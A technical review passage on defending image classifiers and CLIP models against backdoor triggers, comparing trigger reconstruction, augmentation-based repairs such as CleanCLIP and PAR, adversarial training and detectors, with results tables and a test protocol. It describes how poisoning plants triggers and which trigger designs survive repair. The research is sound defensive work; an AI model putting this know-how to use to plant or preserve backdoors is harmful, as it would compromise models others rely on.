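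Some evidence suggests that crops lose their advantage in repairs. When Karim and colleagues adjusted only the masks in a finished model, Cutout and CutMix gave almost the same results. This makes sense if crops work partly by spreading the real trigger, which a clean repair set lacks. Noise also did better in repairs than the logo result would suggest. In *NNoculation*, scattered pixel noise weakened sunglasses and lipstick triggers.

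Research on adversarial patches gives a rough parallel. *The Unseen Adversaries* (2026) tested detectors on patches absent from their training data. Accuracy was 83% with Cutout and 86% with a mixture of standard image alterations, while adding random noise during training brought no improvement.

### Reconstructing the attacker's trigger

In theory, a defender should train on the patches that would do the most damage. Geiping and colleagues tried to compute such patches during training by adjusting each one for five steps to push the network's weights in the direction an attacker would want. Training took about six hours instead of 17 minutes and barely weakened either trigger. They suspect the poor result was due to the objective, the optimisation settings, or the random position and shape of each patch.

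A finished model gives the defender more to work with, because the backdoor is already in it. Wang, Yao and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Cleanse*, search for the smallest pattern that sends clean images to a given class c. They look for a mask m and a pattern t that minimise

`L(f((1 - m) * x + m * t), c) + λ * (sum of m)`

The mask can take any value between 0 and 1. The second term keeps the mask small, and the search adjusts that term's weight λ so that more than 99% of the images are still classified as c. The defender repeats the search for every class. If one class needs a far smaller mask than the rest, it is probably the attacker's target, and the pattern found for it is an estimate of the trigger.

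To repair a model, Wang and colleagues usually took a clean 10% sample of the training data, added the reconstructed trigger to a fifth of those images, kept the correct labels and trained for one epoch. As controls, they used the original trigger in one run and only clean images in another. The first four models in the table have a white square as their trigger. The last two come from the Trojan attack, which uses a trigger designed to excite particular neurons. All figures are attack success rates in per cent.

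| Model | No repair | Clean images only | Reconstructed trigger | Original trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 99.9 | 93.4 | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| German traffic signs | 97.4 | 95.7 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| YouTube faces | 97.2 | 95.1 | 6.7 | 0.0 |
| Public figures' faces | 97.0 | 93.3 | 6.1 | 1.4 |
| Trojan, square | 99.9 | 10.9 | 3.7 | 0.0 |
| Trojan, watermark | 97.6 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

In the white-square models, retraining on clean images alone had almost no effect on the backdoor, so the defence's effect came from the trigger pattern. Retraining with the pattern lowered clean accuracy by at most 3.6 points. This largest drop was in the traffic-sign model, which lost 4.5 points when retrained on clean images alone.

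The reconstructed trigger doesn't have to match the real one exactly. In the model of public figures' faces, the reconstructed mask was less than a third of the size of the real trigger, yet retraining on it cut the attack's success rate from 97% to 6%. In the Trojan square model, the reconstruction was less than a tenth of the trigger's size and sat in a different part of the picture. That case is weaker evidence, because retraining on clean images alone removed most of the backdoor.

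A trigger's position can matter even when its content is identical. Wang and colleagues planted nine white-square triggers in a traffic-sign model, one in each corner, one on each edge and one in the centre, all leading to the same class. One round of reconstructing a trigger and retraining the model removed only one. After three rounds, all nine succeeded less than 5% of the time. If each round reconstructed a single square, the later rounds must also have disabled squares that had not been reconstructed.

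The method worked on squares of random colours as well as white ones, leaving attack success rates below 4.2%. Trigger size was a bigger obstacle than colour. On the traffic signs, when the trigger was larger than 14×14 pixels, about a fifth of the picture, its mask no longer stood out from those of the other classes.

Zhou, Ye and colleagues (2024), in *Evolutionary Trigger Detection and Lightweight Model Repair Based Backdoor Defense*, extract the trigger from images the model receives after deployment. They use a map of the network's attention to locate the trigger roughly, then an evolutionary search to find the smallest influential region. The defender pastes that region onto clean images and, if the model's predictions change, treats it as a trigger and retrains the model on images containing it, with correct labels. This method recovers the attacker's actual pixels, but only after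 the attacker has begun to use them. It is also better suited to patches than to triggers that cover the whole image.

### Training on a range of likely triggers

An estimated trigger may be slightly wrong, so a defender can estimate a range of triggers and draw a new one for each training example. *Trigger-Invariant Contrastive Unlearning for Backdoor Removal* (Chapagain, Hamdi and Boubrahimi, 2026) does this for text, and tests it only on text classifiers. The method first clusters the training texts to find those that are probably poisoned, then takes its range of triggers from the words, phrases or sentence structures that are unusually common in them.

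The repair pairs each clean text with a copy that contains a sampled trigger, and minimises

`classification loss + 1.0 * D + 0.1 * R + 0.05 * W`

D measures how much the trigger changes the predicted probabilities, R measures how much it changes the network's internal representation, and W measures how far the weights have moved from their starting values. D uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two sets of probabilities. If the divergence is at most ε, no class's probability can change by more than √(ε/2). A divergence of 0.02, for example, limits the change to ten percentage points.

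Older unlearning methods increase the model's loss on poisoned examples that carry the attacker's label. This teaches the model to avoid the target class but doesn't teach it which class is correct, so the trigger may cause a different wrong answer. Training on image patches with correct labels avoids this problem.

Chapagain and colleagues tested their method on 45 combinations of five models, three datasets and three attacks. They mainly measured how closely accuracy on triggered text matched that of a model trained only on clean data, and their method came closest in 30 combinations. It did less well on the label flip rate, their equivalent of the ASR, where it beat the rival method listed beside it in only 17. With one language model and a sentence-structure trigger, their method's accuracy gap was 0.4 points and the rival's was 12.1, but 20% of texts still flipped to the target class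 with their method, compared with 6% for the rival.

Each test used the same kind of attack that had planted the backdoor, so the results provide little evidence about unrelated triggers. Chapagain and colleagues acknowledge that the method reduces the backdoor's effect across the triggers it samples but offers no guarantee that covers every possible trigger.

For images, *Backdoor Mitigation in Object Detection via Adversarial Fine-Tuning* (2026) avoids estimating a range by computing new perturbations against the model throughout the repair. Its two defences gave broadly stable results across five types of trigger. Results varied more for attacks that make objects disappear, but those attacks succeeded less than half the time in every case. These findings are better evidence of carry-over than the text results, but the perturbations are not occlusion patches.

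### Several triggers for one backdoor

Abad, Franch and colleagues (2026), in *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor*, argue that many patterns can activate the same backdoor, so retraining on one of them is not enough. They take the average internal representation of triggered images and subtract that of clean images. The result is a direction d, which shows how the trigger shifts the network's internal state. For each test image, they then search for a faint change to the whole picture that maximises

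`-L(f(x'), target class) + β * (φ(x') · d)`

where φ(x') is the internal representation of the altered picture x'. The first term pushes the model towards the target class and the second towards the shift that the original trigger caused.

These alternative triggers kept working after several repairs. After Li and colleagues' neural attention distillation, the original triggers succeeded 8% to 10% of the time on CIFAR-10, but the alternatives succeeded 63% to 85% of the time. Retraining on correctly labelled images with the original trigger cut the success rate of most original triggers to close to chance, but the alternatives often still worked.

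Abad and colleagues next retrained models on the alternative triggers and searched again. With changes of at most 8 brightness levels out of 255, the new alternatives succeeded more than 95% of the time in seven of 24 combinations of dataset, network and attack, six of them on CIFAR-10. On the two datasets with more classes, most success rates lay between 30% and 90%, and a few were below 12%. When changes of up to 32 levels were allowed, 15 of the 24 combinations had success rates above 95%.

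As with adversarial patches, high rates like these don't prove that a backdoor is responsible. The search computes each alternative trigger for a single image, and Abad and colleagues don't report running it on clean models, which would show how much the backdoor adds. A plain search without the direction term succeeded about as often. They say the strongest evidence would be a single pattern that works on many images and models, which they leave to future work.

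*Neural Cleanse* provides something close to that evidence. Its reconstructed triggers use one pattern for all images and succeed more than 97.5% of the time, and in the Trojan models they look quite different from the attacker's. In the Trojan square model, Wang and colleagues removed the neurons that responded most to the reconstructed trigger. That trigger's success rate fell to 10.1%, but the original's stayed at 87.3%, so a defender who tested only the reconstruction would have wrongly thought the repair had worked.

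### The defender's own trigger

Another approach leaves the attacker's backdoor in place and plants a second one to override it. Liu, Sangiovanni-Vincentelli and Yue (2023), in *Beating Backdoor Attack at Its Own Game*, assume that the defender trains on poisoned data and proceed as follows:

1. Use an existing detection method to pick out the most suspicious 5% of the training images.
2. Estimate the correct label of each one, either with a classifier trained on a small trusted set or by comparing it with similar images.
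3. Where the estimate differs from the given label, use the new label and put a 2×2 black stamp in the top left corner.
4. Train as usual, and put the same stamp on every picture the model receives in use.

The network learns that a picture with both the attacker's trigger and the stamp does not belong to the target class. The stamp should have little effect on clean pictures. Liu and colleagues report higher clean accuracy than two earlier defences and, in most cases, the lowest attack success rate, though one of the earlier defences achieved a much lower rate on a dataset with 200 classes.

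The stamp's appearance hardly matters as long as the network can detect it, because the network learns to respond to the stamp and the defender controls exactly what the stamp looks like at test time. Occlusion is harder because it must train the network to ignore a pattern that the attacker chooses.

The defender can also use the stamp to check incoming pictures, by classifying each one with and without it and rejecting any whose two answers differ. But the method depends on finding enough of the poisoned images, and the attacker's backdoor still works whenever the stamp is missing. The method is therefore unsuitable for a model that the defender plans to pass on to others.

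### Why a detector can generalise more widely

Zeng, Park and colleagues (2021), in *Rethinking the Backdoor Attacks' Triggers*, trained a detector to tell clean pictures from copies altered in ways much like the fills above, with white or coloured blocks, random noise, shadows or faint overlays. They tested it on the triggers of published attacks, none of which appeared in its training data. It caught 98.5% of triggered pictures on average across three datasets.

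The detector receives the picture's frequency spectrum instead of the picture itself. The spectrum separates gradual changes in brightness from abrupt ones, and natural photographs consist mostly of gradual changes. A pasted square adds sharp edges, and overlaying an unrelated image disturbs the smooth relation between neighbouring pixels, so very different triggers leave a similar excess of fine detail.

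A second detector was trained on the same alterations but given ordinary pixels instead of frequencies. On CIFAR-10 it caught 1.4% of pictures with a white square and 31% of those with a faint overlay, while the frequency detector caught 90.5% and 96.3%. The training alterations included both white blocks and overlays, so their resemblance to the triggers was not enough on its own, even for a detector.

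The problem is harder for a classifier. The detector can treat any unusual fine detail as suspicious, but a classifier needs edges and textures to tell a cat from a dog, so it has to keep using them while ignoring those of the trigger.

On German traffic signs, the frequency detector's accuracy figures imply that it also flagged about 12% of clean pictures. A detector trained on CIFAR-10 and applied directly to the traffic signs caught at least 96% of each kind of trigger but flagged about 63% of clean signs. Further tuning reduced the false alarms, but the detector then missed more than half of the overlays. Zeng and colleagues also designed smooth triggers that lack the excess fine detail.

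*Beyond Small Patches* (2026) describes TRIM, a method that finds and removes suspicious image regions. On CIFAR-10, it cut the success rate of a single trigger from 97.2% to 3.3%, and of a trigger split into several parts from 88.2% to 2.0%. TRIM compares regions with stored representations of triggers, so it is less reliable against patterns that change from one image to the next.

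## Testing whether protection carries over to other triggers

A low attack success rate against one trigger shows only that a defence works on that trigger. To find out whether the protection carries over, a tester has to plant different triggers in several models, apply the same defence to each and compare the results. Many published comparisons also change the trigger's size, its strength or the learning rate, which makes it hard to tell how much the augmentation contributed.

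### A test protocol

The following steps avoid most of these problems:

1. Hold out whole families of triggers, such as noise patches, content patches, faint overlays or warps. If the defender chooses a learning rate by its effect on a striped patch, striped patches no longer count as unseen.
2. Within a comparison, change only the trigger's content. A noise patch and a striped patch should have the same size, position and opacity, and about the same ASR before the defence.
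3. For each trigger, fine-tune one copy of the model with the augmentation and another without it, using the same images, learning rate and number of steps.
4. Repeat everything with several random seeds and several target classes.
5. Report clean accuracy beside the ASR, along with the share of triggered images that receive their correct label. Also try each trigger on a model that nobody has poisoned, because some triggers fool clean models too.

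Size and position need to stay fixed because they affect an attack on their own. The 2023 *SoK* on trigger characteristics (not the 2025 review of defences) found that trigger size affected the ASR more than the poisoning rate did, and that no colour or position worked best for every dataset and model.

*Towards A Critical Evaluation of Robustness for Deep Learning Backdoor Countermeasures* (2022) points out that most defences make strong assumptions about a trigger's size and pattern, which may not hold in practice. Most also assume that the trigger works on images of every class. The trigger of a source-specific backdoor works only on images from classes the attacker has chosen, and most countermeasures fail against this kind of backdoor. Averaging the ASR over all classes can hide it, so it helps to report the ASR for each true class as well.

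The share of correct labels can stay low even when the ASR falls. In *Backdoor Mitigation in Object Detection via Adversarial Fine-Tuning*, the strongest repair cut the median ASR on one set of photographs to 16.3%, but the detector still found the true object at a median rate of only 67.6%. That study repeated its main tests over five random choices of clean data. Zhao and Wressnegger's results for CBD showed that one run is not enough.

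With the control run from step 3, a tester can express carry-over as a ratio:

`gain = ASR after plain fine-tuning - ASR after fine-tuning with augmentation`

`carry-over = gain on the unrelated trigger / gain on the related trigger`

In a hypothetical example, plain fine-tuning leaves the attack success rate at 80% for both a noise patch and a striped patch. Adding noise patches to the training images lowers it to 20% for the noise patch and 70% for the striped one. These are gains of 60 and 10 points, so the carry-over is one sixth. The ratio means little if plain fine-tuning has already removed one of the backdoors, because the augmentation can't then improve on that result.

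None of the experiments below meets all five conditions, but together they cover most of them.

### How CleanCLIP uses augmentation

The most detailed evidence concerns CLIP, an OpenAI model that matches pictures with captions. Its image encoder and text encoder turn pictures and captions into lists of numbers called embeddings. Training gives matching pictures and captions similar embeddings. To classify a picture, the user compares its embedding with those of captions such as "a photo of a banana" and picks the closest. An attacker can plant a backdoor by adding a trigger to some training pictures and giving them captions that name the target class.

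CleanCLIP, a repair method from 2023, fine-tunes a suspect model on clean pictures and captions with the loss

`L = L_CLIP + λ * L_aug`

L_CLIP is the loss that CLIP normally uses for training, and it preserves the model's ordinary abilities. L_aug has one part for pictures and one for text. For picture n in a batch, the picture part is

`-log( exp(s(x_n, x'_n)) / sum over k of exp(s(x_n, x'_k)) )`

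where x'_k is an altered copy of picture k and s measures how similar two embeddings are. This loss is small when each picture's embedding is closer to that of its own altered copy than to those of the other altered copies. The text part does the same with altered captions. CleanCLIP alters the pictures with AutoAugment, a collection of strong distortions and colour changes, and normally sets λ to 1.

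L_aug trains each encoder separately, which should weaken false links between images and captions. It also trains the image encoder to ignore alterations to the images, so training on an alteration that looks like the trigger can weaken the backdoor.

### Noise triggers and structured triggers

In *Perturb and Recover* (posted in December 2024, later accepted to CVPR Findings 2026), Singh, Croce and Hein tested CleanCLIP on triggers with regular patterns. They planted each backdoor by fine-tuning a CLIP model on 400,000 captioned pictures, 2,000 of which (0.5%) carried the trigger and a caption naming a banana. They then repaired the model with 250,000 separate, clean pairs and measured how often it labelled triggered ImageNet photographs as bananas.

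The patch triggers cover about 0.5% of the picture and are either random noise or brightly coloured stripes one pixel wide. The overlay triggers place noise, stripes, low-contrast triangles or the red word "Watermarked" over the picture. The table shows attack success rates in per cent for CLIP models whose image encoder is either ResNet-50 or the transformer ViT-B/32.

| Trigger | ResNet-50, no repair | ResNet-50, CleanCLIP | ViT-B/32, no repair | ViT-B/32, CleanCLIP |
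|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise patch | 99.2 | 14.5 | 89.9 | 6.4 |
| Striped patch | 99.8 | 62.3 | 99.1 | 86.8 |
| Noise overlay | 99.4 | 19.5 | 50.9 | 0.1 |
| Striped overlay | 95.6 | 61.8 | 99.8 | 15.2 |
| Triangle overlay | 85.7 | 48.7 | 99.7 | 91.4 |
| Text overlay | 95.6 | 42.4 | 99.8 | 62.9 |

CleanCLIP lowered clean accuracy by about four or five percentage points in every case. With both encoders, each structured trigger remained more effective after the repair than the noise trigger of the same kind. The two patches give the best comparison because they differ mainly in content. After the repair, the striped patch's ASR was 48 points higher than the noise patch's with ResNet-50 and 80 points higher with ViT-B/32.

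The overlays also differ in strength. The noise makes up 20% of each pixel's value, the triangles 15%, the stripes only 3%, and the text 50%, but only where the letters are. The noise overlay was also weak from the start on ViT-B/32, where it succeeded only half the time. These comparisons therefore show that some structured overlays survive CleanCLIP, but not that structure alone is the reason.

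The ranking of the overlays also changed with the encoder. Stripes were the hardest overlay to remove from ResNet-50 but the easiest structured one to remove from ViT-B/32. The augmentations were the same for both encoders, so a trigger's resemblance to them can't explain the change.

The target class also made a large difference. After CleanCLIP, the striped patch in the ResNet-50 model succeeded 62.3% of the time when the target was "banana", 37.7% when it was "refrigerator" and 72.9% when it was "strawberry". That 35-point range is not far short of the 48-point gap between the noise and striped patches. Singh and colleagues report the noise patch only for "banana", so the gap for other targets is unknown.

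### Adding stripes to the augmentations

Singh and colleagues suggest that CleanCLIP removes noise triggers because its augmentations probably include random noise, whereas none of them resemble striped or text triggers. Li and colleagues reached a similar conclusion about Cutout and mixup in their own repairs.

An experiment in the appendix tests this resemblance explanation directly. Singh and colleagues added stripes to CleanCLIP's augmentations and repaired two of the ResNet-50 models again. The striped overlay's ASR fell from 61.8% to 0.1%, but the text overlay's fell only from 42.4% to 34.6%. Clean accuracy barely changed. Only the augmentations differed between the runs, so this is the strongest evidence that a repair works better when the augmentation resembles the trigger.

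If the original CleanCLIP run serves as the control, the gain is 61.7 points against stripes and 7.8 points against text, so about one eighth of the protection carries over. Even that may be due to chance, because Singh and colleagues did not repeat this experiment. Three runs of their own repair method on the striped patch had a standard deviation of 6.1 points. If CleanCLIP varies as much, the difference between two single runs has a standard deviation of about 8.6 points, which is more than the 7.8-point gain against text.

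They point out that removing a known trigger is easy and that no defender can add every possible pattern. But they added only one pattern in their experiment. A mixture of stripes, shapes, letters and logos might teach the encoder something more general, but they did not test one.

### Results that resemblance does not explain

CleanCLIP also reduced a warping trigger's ASR from 99.2% to 0%. The simpler explanation is that this backdoor is fragile, since the repair that Singh and colleagues propose also reduced its ASR to 0%, using only noise and small blank boxes, which do not look like a warp. Resemblance could also explain the result, because AutoAugment includes shears and rotations that bend the picture somewhat as a warp does. But almost any trigger resembles some operation in such a large collection, so resemblance can be made to fit every result after the event and predicts very little.

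The explanation for noise triggers has a similar weakness. It depends on whether CleanCLIP's version of AutoAugment adds random noise, because the version first published has geometric and colour operations but no random noise. Singh and colleagues say only that noise is the most likely reason.

RoCLIP is a harder case because it uses the same augmentations as CleanCLIP. It is designed for training on poisoned data, and at regular intervals it trains on altered images paired with captions retrieved from a changing pool. In the ResNet-50 model, RoCLIP left the noise patch at 75.1% and the striped patch at 82.0%, so it failed even against the patch that supposedly resembles its augmentations. But it cut the noise overlay to 1.5% and the striped overlay to 7.0%. Triangles and text remained at 37.1% and 59.1%.

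Two differences from CleanCLIP may be responsible. Singh and colleagues ran RoCLIP on the poisoned data itself, which could have kept reinforcing the backdoor. RoCLIP also lowered clean accuracy from about 57% to 48%, which suggests it changed the model more. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of either difference, but it shows that knowing the augmentations is not enough to predict which triggers will survive.

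The learning rate also had a very large effect. These are the results for CleanCLIP and the striped patch in the ResNet-50 model, after five epochs with the same batch size:

| Learning rate | ASR (%) | Clean accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.00001 | 89.1 | 55.5 |
| 0.00002 | 62.3 | 53.0 |
| 0.00003 | 16.8 | 49.8 |

Raising the weight λ of the augmentation loss, even to 1,000, left the ASR roughly unchanged. Singh and colleagues conclude that CleanCLIP removes this backdoor only by moving the model far from its original state, which lowers its accuracy, and that the augmentation loss contributes nothing. This fits the resemblance explanation, since an augmentation unlike the trigger should have no effect. Singh and colleagues report this test only for the striped patch. Repeating it on the noise patch would be more informative, because if a larger λ lowered the noise patch's ASR but not the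 striped patch's, that would link the difference to the augmentation.

The striped patch was not held out either, because Singh and colleagues used it to choose the settings for all the repairs they compared. That should have helped the repairs against stripes, which makes the trigger's survival more surprising.

### What plain fine-tuning does on its own

*Perturb and Recover* has no run that uses clean data without augmentation, but *GARD* (Wang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) does. Wang, Cai and colleagues tested six backdoors in the same two kinds of CLIP model, fine-tuning each on 500,000 clean pairs with and without CleanCLIP's augmentation loss. They repeated the ViT-B/32 tests with 20,000 labelled ImageNet pictures. The table gives attack success rates in per cent for four of the triggers. Before repair, all four succeeded at least 98% of the time.

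| Trigger | ViT-B/32, plain | ViT-B/32, CleanCLIP | ResNet-50, plain | ResNet-50, CleanCLIP | ViT-B/32, 20,000 pictures, plain | ViT-B/32, 20,000 pictures, CleanCLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yellow patch, 16×16 | 44.1 | 31.5 | 35.6 | 22.0 | 99.7 | 99.8 |
| White patch, 40×40 | 0.1 | 0.0 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 5.0 | 1.0 |
| Faint overlay | 75.7 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 90.1 | 33.4 |
| Wave-like stripes | 22.8 | 8.0 | 5.7 | 1.2 | 93.2 | 91.0 |

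Plain fine-tuning accounts for much of what CleanCLIP appears to achieve. On its own, it removed the faint-overlay backdoor from the ResNet-50 model and the white-patch backdoor from both models. With the larger repair set, it cut the yellow patch's ASR by more than half, and the augmentation lowered it by only another 13 or 14 points.

The augmentation mattered most clearly for the faint overlay in the ViT-B/32 model. CleanCLIP lowered the ASR by 76 points more than plain fine-tuning with the larger repair set, and by 57 points more with the smaller one. Wang and colleagues don't describe the overlay's pattern, but it has the same 20% strength as the noise overlay in *Perturb and Recover*. If the overlay is also random noise, this result supports the idea that CleanCLIP is especially good at removing noise.

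With the smaller repair set, the augmentation had almost no effect on the yellow patch or wave-like stripe triggers, so a defender who has only a few thousand trusted pictures can't rely on protection that researchers measured with half a million. The two repair sets also came from different sources, so size may not be the only reason the results differed.

### Perturb and Recover's own repair

Singh and colleagues propose a repair called PAR that deliberately moves the model away from its poisoned state. Its loss is

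`L = L_CLIP - L_pert`

L_pert is the average of a term for the image encoder and a term for the text encoder. For pictures, the term is

`S = average of |φ(x) - φ_P(x)|²`

where φ(x) is the current embedding of a clean picture and φ_P(x) is its embedding in the poisoned model. Because the loss subtracts this distance, training makes it larger. Each term switches off once its distance passes 2.15. Embeddings have length 1, so S equals 2 minus twice the average cosine of the angle between the old and new embeddings. A value of 2.15 corresponds to a cosine of about −0.08, which means that a typical embedding has turned through slightly more than a right angle. Meanwhile, L_CLIP teaches the model to match clean pictures and captions again, and nothing in the clean data rebuilds the link to the trigger.

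PAR left a lower ASR than CleanCLIP for all six triggers in the first table, with both encoders and at about the same clean accuracy. In the ResNet-50 model, the ASR after PAR was 6.3% for the noise patch and 42.4% for the striped patch. For the overlays, it was 0% for noise, 0.1% for stripes, 10.3% for triangles and 18.1% for text. The striped patch was also the hardest trigger to remove from the ViT-B/32 model, with an ASR of 50.1%.

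Singh and colleagues describe PAR as having no bias towards particular triggers, but it uses light augmentation. It adds random noise to half of the pictures and a Cutout box to half. The box covers 0.5% to 1% of the picture, about 16 to 22 pixels per side, which is close to the size of their patch triggers.

Against the striped overlay, PAR left an attack success rate of 18.7% with Cutout alone, 0.2% with noise alone and 0.1% with both. Using both also gave the best clean accuracy. No run left out both augmentations, so the results don't show how much of PAR's effect comes from pushing the embeddings away and how much comes from the noise.

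CleanCLIP's failure on striped patches may not be due entirely to its choice of augmentations. A striped patch survived PAR much better than a noise patch did, even though PAR uses no strong distortions. PAR's light noise may explain the difference, or stripes may be harder than noise for any repair to remove, in which case part of CleanCLIP's failure has the same cause. Plain fine-tuning of two models, one with a noise patch and one with a striped patch of the same size, would show whether stripes are harder to remove, but neither *Perturb and Recover* nor *GARD* includes that comparison.

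PAR is also sensitive to its training schedule. With CleanCLIP's schedule, the striped patch remained at 51.5% instead of 42.4%, and the striped overlay at 25.4% instead of 0.1%. When Wang and colleagues ran PAR with lower learning rates, it reduced all six of their attacks on the ResNet-50 model to 2.5% or less, but on ViT-B/32 it left the wave-like stripes at 43.2%, which was worse than plain fine-tuning.

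### Triggers that cover the whole image

Ordinary augmentation can help an attack that uses a global trigger. In *Enhancing Clean Label Backdoor Attack with Two-phase Specific Triggers*, Luo, Li and colleagues (2022) poisoned 5% of a ten-class photograph dataset, leaving the labels correct. They then fine-tuned a ResNet-18 for one epoch, with or without random rotations, crops and flips.

The augmentation reduced the ASR of a square in the corner from 15.0% to 10.5%. The ASR of faint noise over the whole picture rose from 41.3% to 63.3%. The ASR of a third trigger, which a network computed separately for each picture, fell only from 95.5% to 93.4%. Luo and colleagues suggest that rotations and crops can destroy or move a fixed patch but leave enough of a global trigger for the model to learn. Turner and colleagues saw something similar when they put a trigger in all four corners of each picture.

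These are single runs, and the corner square hardly worked even without augmentation. The third trigger sent 45.7% of pictures to the target class even in a model without a backdoor, so its high ASR is partly an ordinary adversarial effect. The increase for the noise trigger is the most important result, because it shows that an augmentation can do harm if the trigger survives it. None of the alterations covered part of the picture, so the experiment doesn't show whether Cutout or CutMix would have the same effect.

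### Training on the worst alterations

Adversarial training replaces random alterations with the most damaging ones. It looks for the weights θ that minimise

`average over images of max L(f(x'), y) over all allowed x'`

where the defender decides which altered images x' to allow. Earlier studies disagreed about whether this weakens backdoors or strengthens them. Gao, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *On the Effectiveness of Adversarial Training against Backdoor Attacks*, found that the result depends on the kind of alteration.

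Networks were trained on poisoned CIFAR-10 data with two main kinds of alteration. Spatial alterations move pixels, while bounded alterations change each pixel's value by no more than a set amount. Small spatial alterations reduced the attack success rate of a 3×3 checkerboard trigger from 100% to 3.0%. Bounded alterations of up to 12 brightness levels out of 255 left it at 100%. A limit of 16 levels removed the backdoor, but clean accuracy fell to about 70%.

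The results were reversed when the trigger was a faint Hello Kitty picture laid over the whole image. Bounded alterations of up to four levels reduced the ASR from 98.5% to 4.6%, while spatial alterations did not work well.

Resemblance between the augmentation and the trigger explains only the second of these successes. Small changes to every pixel are much like a faint overlay, but moving pixels is not like adding a checkerboard. Gao and colleagues suggest that moving the pixels distorts the checkerboard in the poisoned training images. This can happen only when the defender trains on poisoned data.

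Random alterations of the same two kinds were much less effective than adversarial ones. At a clean accuracy of about 84%, the checkerboard trigger succeeded 45.0% of the time with random spatial alterations and 3.0% with adversarial ones. At about 87%, the overlay trigger succeeded 56.9% of the time with random noise and 4.6% with adversarial changes. An augmentation of the right kind can therefore still give poor protection if it rarely produces difficult examples.

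The 2023 journal version adds a test of CutMix and mixup against a patch attack that changes the labels, which Borgnia and colleagues had left out. Gao and colleagues report that both augmentations weakened the attack when the labels were correct but gave results "far from satisfactory" when the attacker had changed them. The promising CutMix results on correctly labelled poison therefore don't carry over to the most common form of the attack, even when the trigger is a small patch.

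Since a defender doesn't know the trigger, Gao and colleagues combined both kinds of adversarial alteration. In the 2022 version, this reduced the average attack success rate across seven CIFAR-10 attacks from 97.2% to 2.4%, but clean accuracy fell from 94.4% to 81.6%. On CIFAR-100, clean accuracy fell from about 76% to 57%, and a faint noise overlay still succeeded 22.9% of the time. The combination protects against more triggers because it includes more kinds of alteration, not because protection from one kind carries over to another.

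### Carry-over between local and global triggers

*GARD* measures carry-over between trigger families most directly. Its repair method, also called GARD, computes two alterations for each clean picture. One changes every pixel slightly, and the other puts a 32×32 patch in the centre. Both move the picture's embedding as far as possible from its original position, and training then brings it back. With both alterations, Wang and colleagues reduced the success rates of all six attacks to below 1% in both CLIP models.

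They also tested each alteration separately on two triggers that the attacker had computed from the model, a 16×16 patch in the bottom-right corner and a faint change to the whole picture. The table shows attack success rates in per cent.

| Repair | Local trigger | Global trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Clean pictures only | 99.9 | 73.9 |
| Computed patches | 0.3 | 36.6 |
| Computed whole-image changes | 99.8 | 1.0 |
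| Both | 0.8 | 0.6 |

The patches protected against a trigger with a different position, size and pattern, so protection can carry over widely among local triggers if the defender computes the patches instead of drawing them at random. The patches also had to be large enough. A 16×16 patch left the local trigger with an attack success rate of 6.6%, while patches at least 24 pixels on each side brought it below 1%.

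Protection carried over much less to the other family. Patches gained 99.6 points on the local trigger and 37.3 on the global one, a ratio of 0.37. Whole-image changes gained 72.9 points on the global trigger and almost nothing on the local one. These are single runs with one target class. Another plain fine-tuning run in the same paper, apparently on the same 20,000 pictures, left the global trigger at 82.9% instead of 73.9%, so the 0.37 ratio is only approximate.

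Standard adversarial training, which uses only whole-image changes, shows the same divide. In the ResNet-50 model, it reduced the success rates of the faint overlay and the wave-like stripes to 0.2% or less, but the yellow patch still succeeded 54.0% of the time and the computed patch 76.6%.

### Unseen adversarial patches

Adversarial patches differ from backdoor triggers because they don't rely on anything planted in the model, but research on them offers a good example of a hold-out test. In *The Unseen Adversaries* (2026), Kumar and Agarwal trained detectors to recognise pictures containing one of ten patches, tested them on the other nine, and repeated this for each patch.

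When the test pictures contained the same patch as the training pictures, the best detector was about 99% accurate. On unseen patches, the best average accuracy was 79.9% on one set of photographs and 76.9% on another. The best detector for known patches was not the best for unseen ones, so relying on results from known patches can lead to the wrong choice of defence.

On the first set of photographs, the detector's average accuracy on the other nine patches also varied with the patch it had learned from, ranging from 73% to 86%. Accuracy without augmentation was 85%, compared with the 83% reported earlier for Cutout, so blank boxes brought no improvement.

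### Augmentations, triggers and success rates

The table collects the main backdoor results. Each row compares an augmentation with the closest run that lacks it. Where that run is an unrepaired model, the difference also includes the effect of fine-tuning. The CleanCLIP rows with an unrepaired model or added stripes are for ResNet-50, and those with plain fine-tuning are for ViT-B/32.

| Augmentation | Trigger | Compared with | ASR without (%) | ASR with (%) |
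|---|---|---|---|---|
| CleanCLIP | Noise patch | Unrepaired model | 99.2 | 14.5 |
| CleanCLIP | Striped patch | Unrepaired model | 99.8 | 62.3 |
| CleanCLIP | Warp | Unrepaired model | 99.2 | 0.0 |
| CleanCLIP with stripes added | Striped overlay | CleanCLIP | 61.8 | 0.1 |
| CleanCLIP with stripes added | Text overlay | CleanCLIP | 42.4 | 34.6 |
| CleanCLIP | Yellow patch | Plain fine-tuning | 44.1 | 31.5 |
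| CleanCLIP | Faint overlay | Plain fine-tuning | 75.7 | 0.1 |
| Computed patches | Computed global trigger | Plain fine-tuning | 73.9 | 36.6 |
| Computed whole-image changes | Computed patch | Plain fine-tuning | 99.9 | 99.8 |
| Rotations, crops and flips | Square in the corner | Training without them | 15.0 | 10.5 |
| Rotations, crops and flips | Noise over the whole image | Training without them | 41.3 | 63.3 |
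| Random spatial alterations | 3×3 checkerboard | Ordinary training | 100 | 45.0 |
| Adversarial spatial alterations | 3×3 checkerboard | Ordinary training | 100 | 3.0 |
| Adversarial bounded alterations | Hello Kitty overlay | Ordinary training | 98.5 | 4.6 |

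## Triggers that survive occlusion, and what defenders add

Few of the attackers in the experiments so far prepared for occlusion. Stripes survived CleanCLIP at least partly because they look unlike its augmentations, but some triggers survive for reasons that have little to do with appearance. The attacker may have placed several copies of the trigger in each picture, or the backdoor may need only some of the trigger's parts. The attacker can also use the poisoned data to train the network to respond to one exact pattern and ignore similar ones.

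### Repeated triggers

A box removes a trigger from a training picture only if it covers every copy. In the tests by Turner and colleagues described earlier, a trigger in one corner worked about as well as the same trigger repeated in all four when there was no augmentation. Flips and crops nearly disabled the single-corner trigger but strengthened the four-corner one. A two-pixel crop can cut off most of a 3×3 pattern in one corner, but with four copies, some always stay in view.

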